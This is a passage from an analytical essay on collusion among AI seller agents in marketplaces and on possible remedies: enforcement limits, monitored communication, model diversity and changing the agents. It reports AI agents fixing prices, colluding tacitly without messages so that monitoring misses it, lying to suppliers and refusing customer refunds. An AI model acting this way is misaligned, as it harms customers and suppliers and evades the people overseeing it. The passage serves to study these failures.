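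Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that better cooperation within a group can harm those outside it. They also considered the worry that research on cooperation will teach agents to coerce, and replied that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides have them, while gains in cooperative skill add up. This argument is less reassuring about collusion, because customers who each buy one bottle have no cooperative skill to match the sellers' unless their own agents start to bargain together.

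Another reply is to deny colluding agents any mechanism that needs a third party. A marketplace can enforce delivery contracts but refuse to enforce price floors, much as courts do with cartel agreements. The vending contest gives this some support, since the sellers' agreements kept breaking when management would not police them. But customers may gain little when agreements break, as the example with prices of $2.14 shows, and sellers that learn to punish one another effectively for cheating will not need an enforcer.

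Designers could also restrict private communication or have people monitor it. That might catch explicit agreements, but Anthropic's sellers colluded without messages. Restrictions could also block useful communication. The agents in the programming conflict needed some way to discover that their instructions clashed, and Anthropic suggests a central forum as a possible remedy for agents that overload shared resources. A forum that people can read seems better than private channels or no communication, though it wouldn't stop sellers from colluding just by watching one another's prices.

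Using different models might make it harder for agents to collude, because copies of the same model tend to act alike. But the July contest is evidence that variety is not enough, since its three contestants came from three developers and still agreed on prices.

Changing the agents produced the most encouraging result. In September 2026, Andon Labs ran four games between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and none of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times, whereas its predecessor had joined or proposed a cartel in every game. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers, so its refusals to collude did not reflect general honesty. The other two models also deceived suppliers. Four games is a small sample, and because no model was willing to collude, the games didn't test whether an agent would keep refusing when two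 rivals pressed it to join.

One seller's refusal to join a cartel can be enough to protect customers. In the example, a seller that keeps charging $1.60 sells all 40 bottles, so the other two must match its price or sell nothing. Once they do, it earns about $1.33 a day instead of the $6.50 it could have earned by joining the cartel. Its owner therefore has a reason to replace it with an agent that will join.
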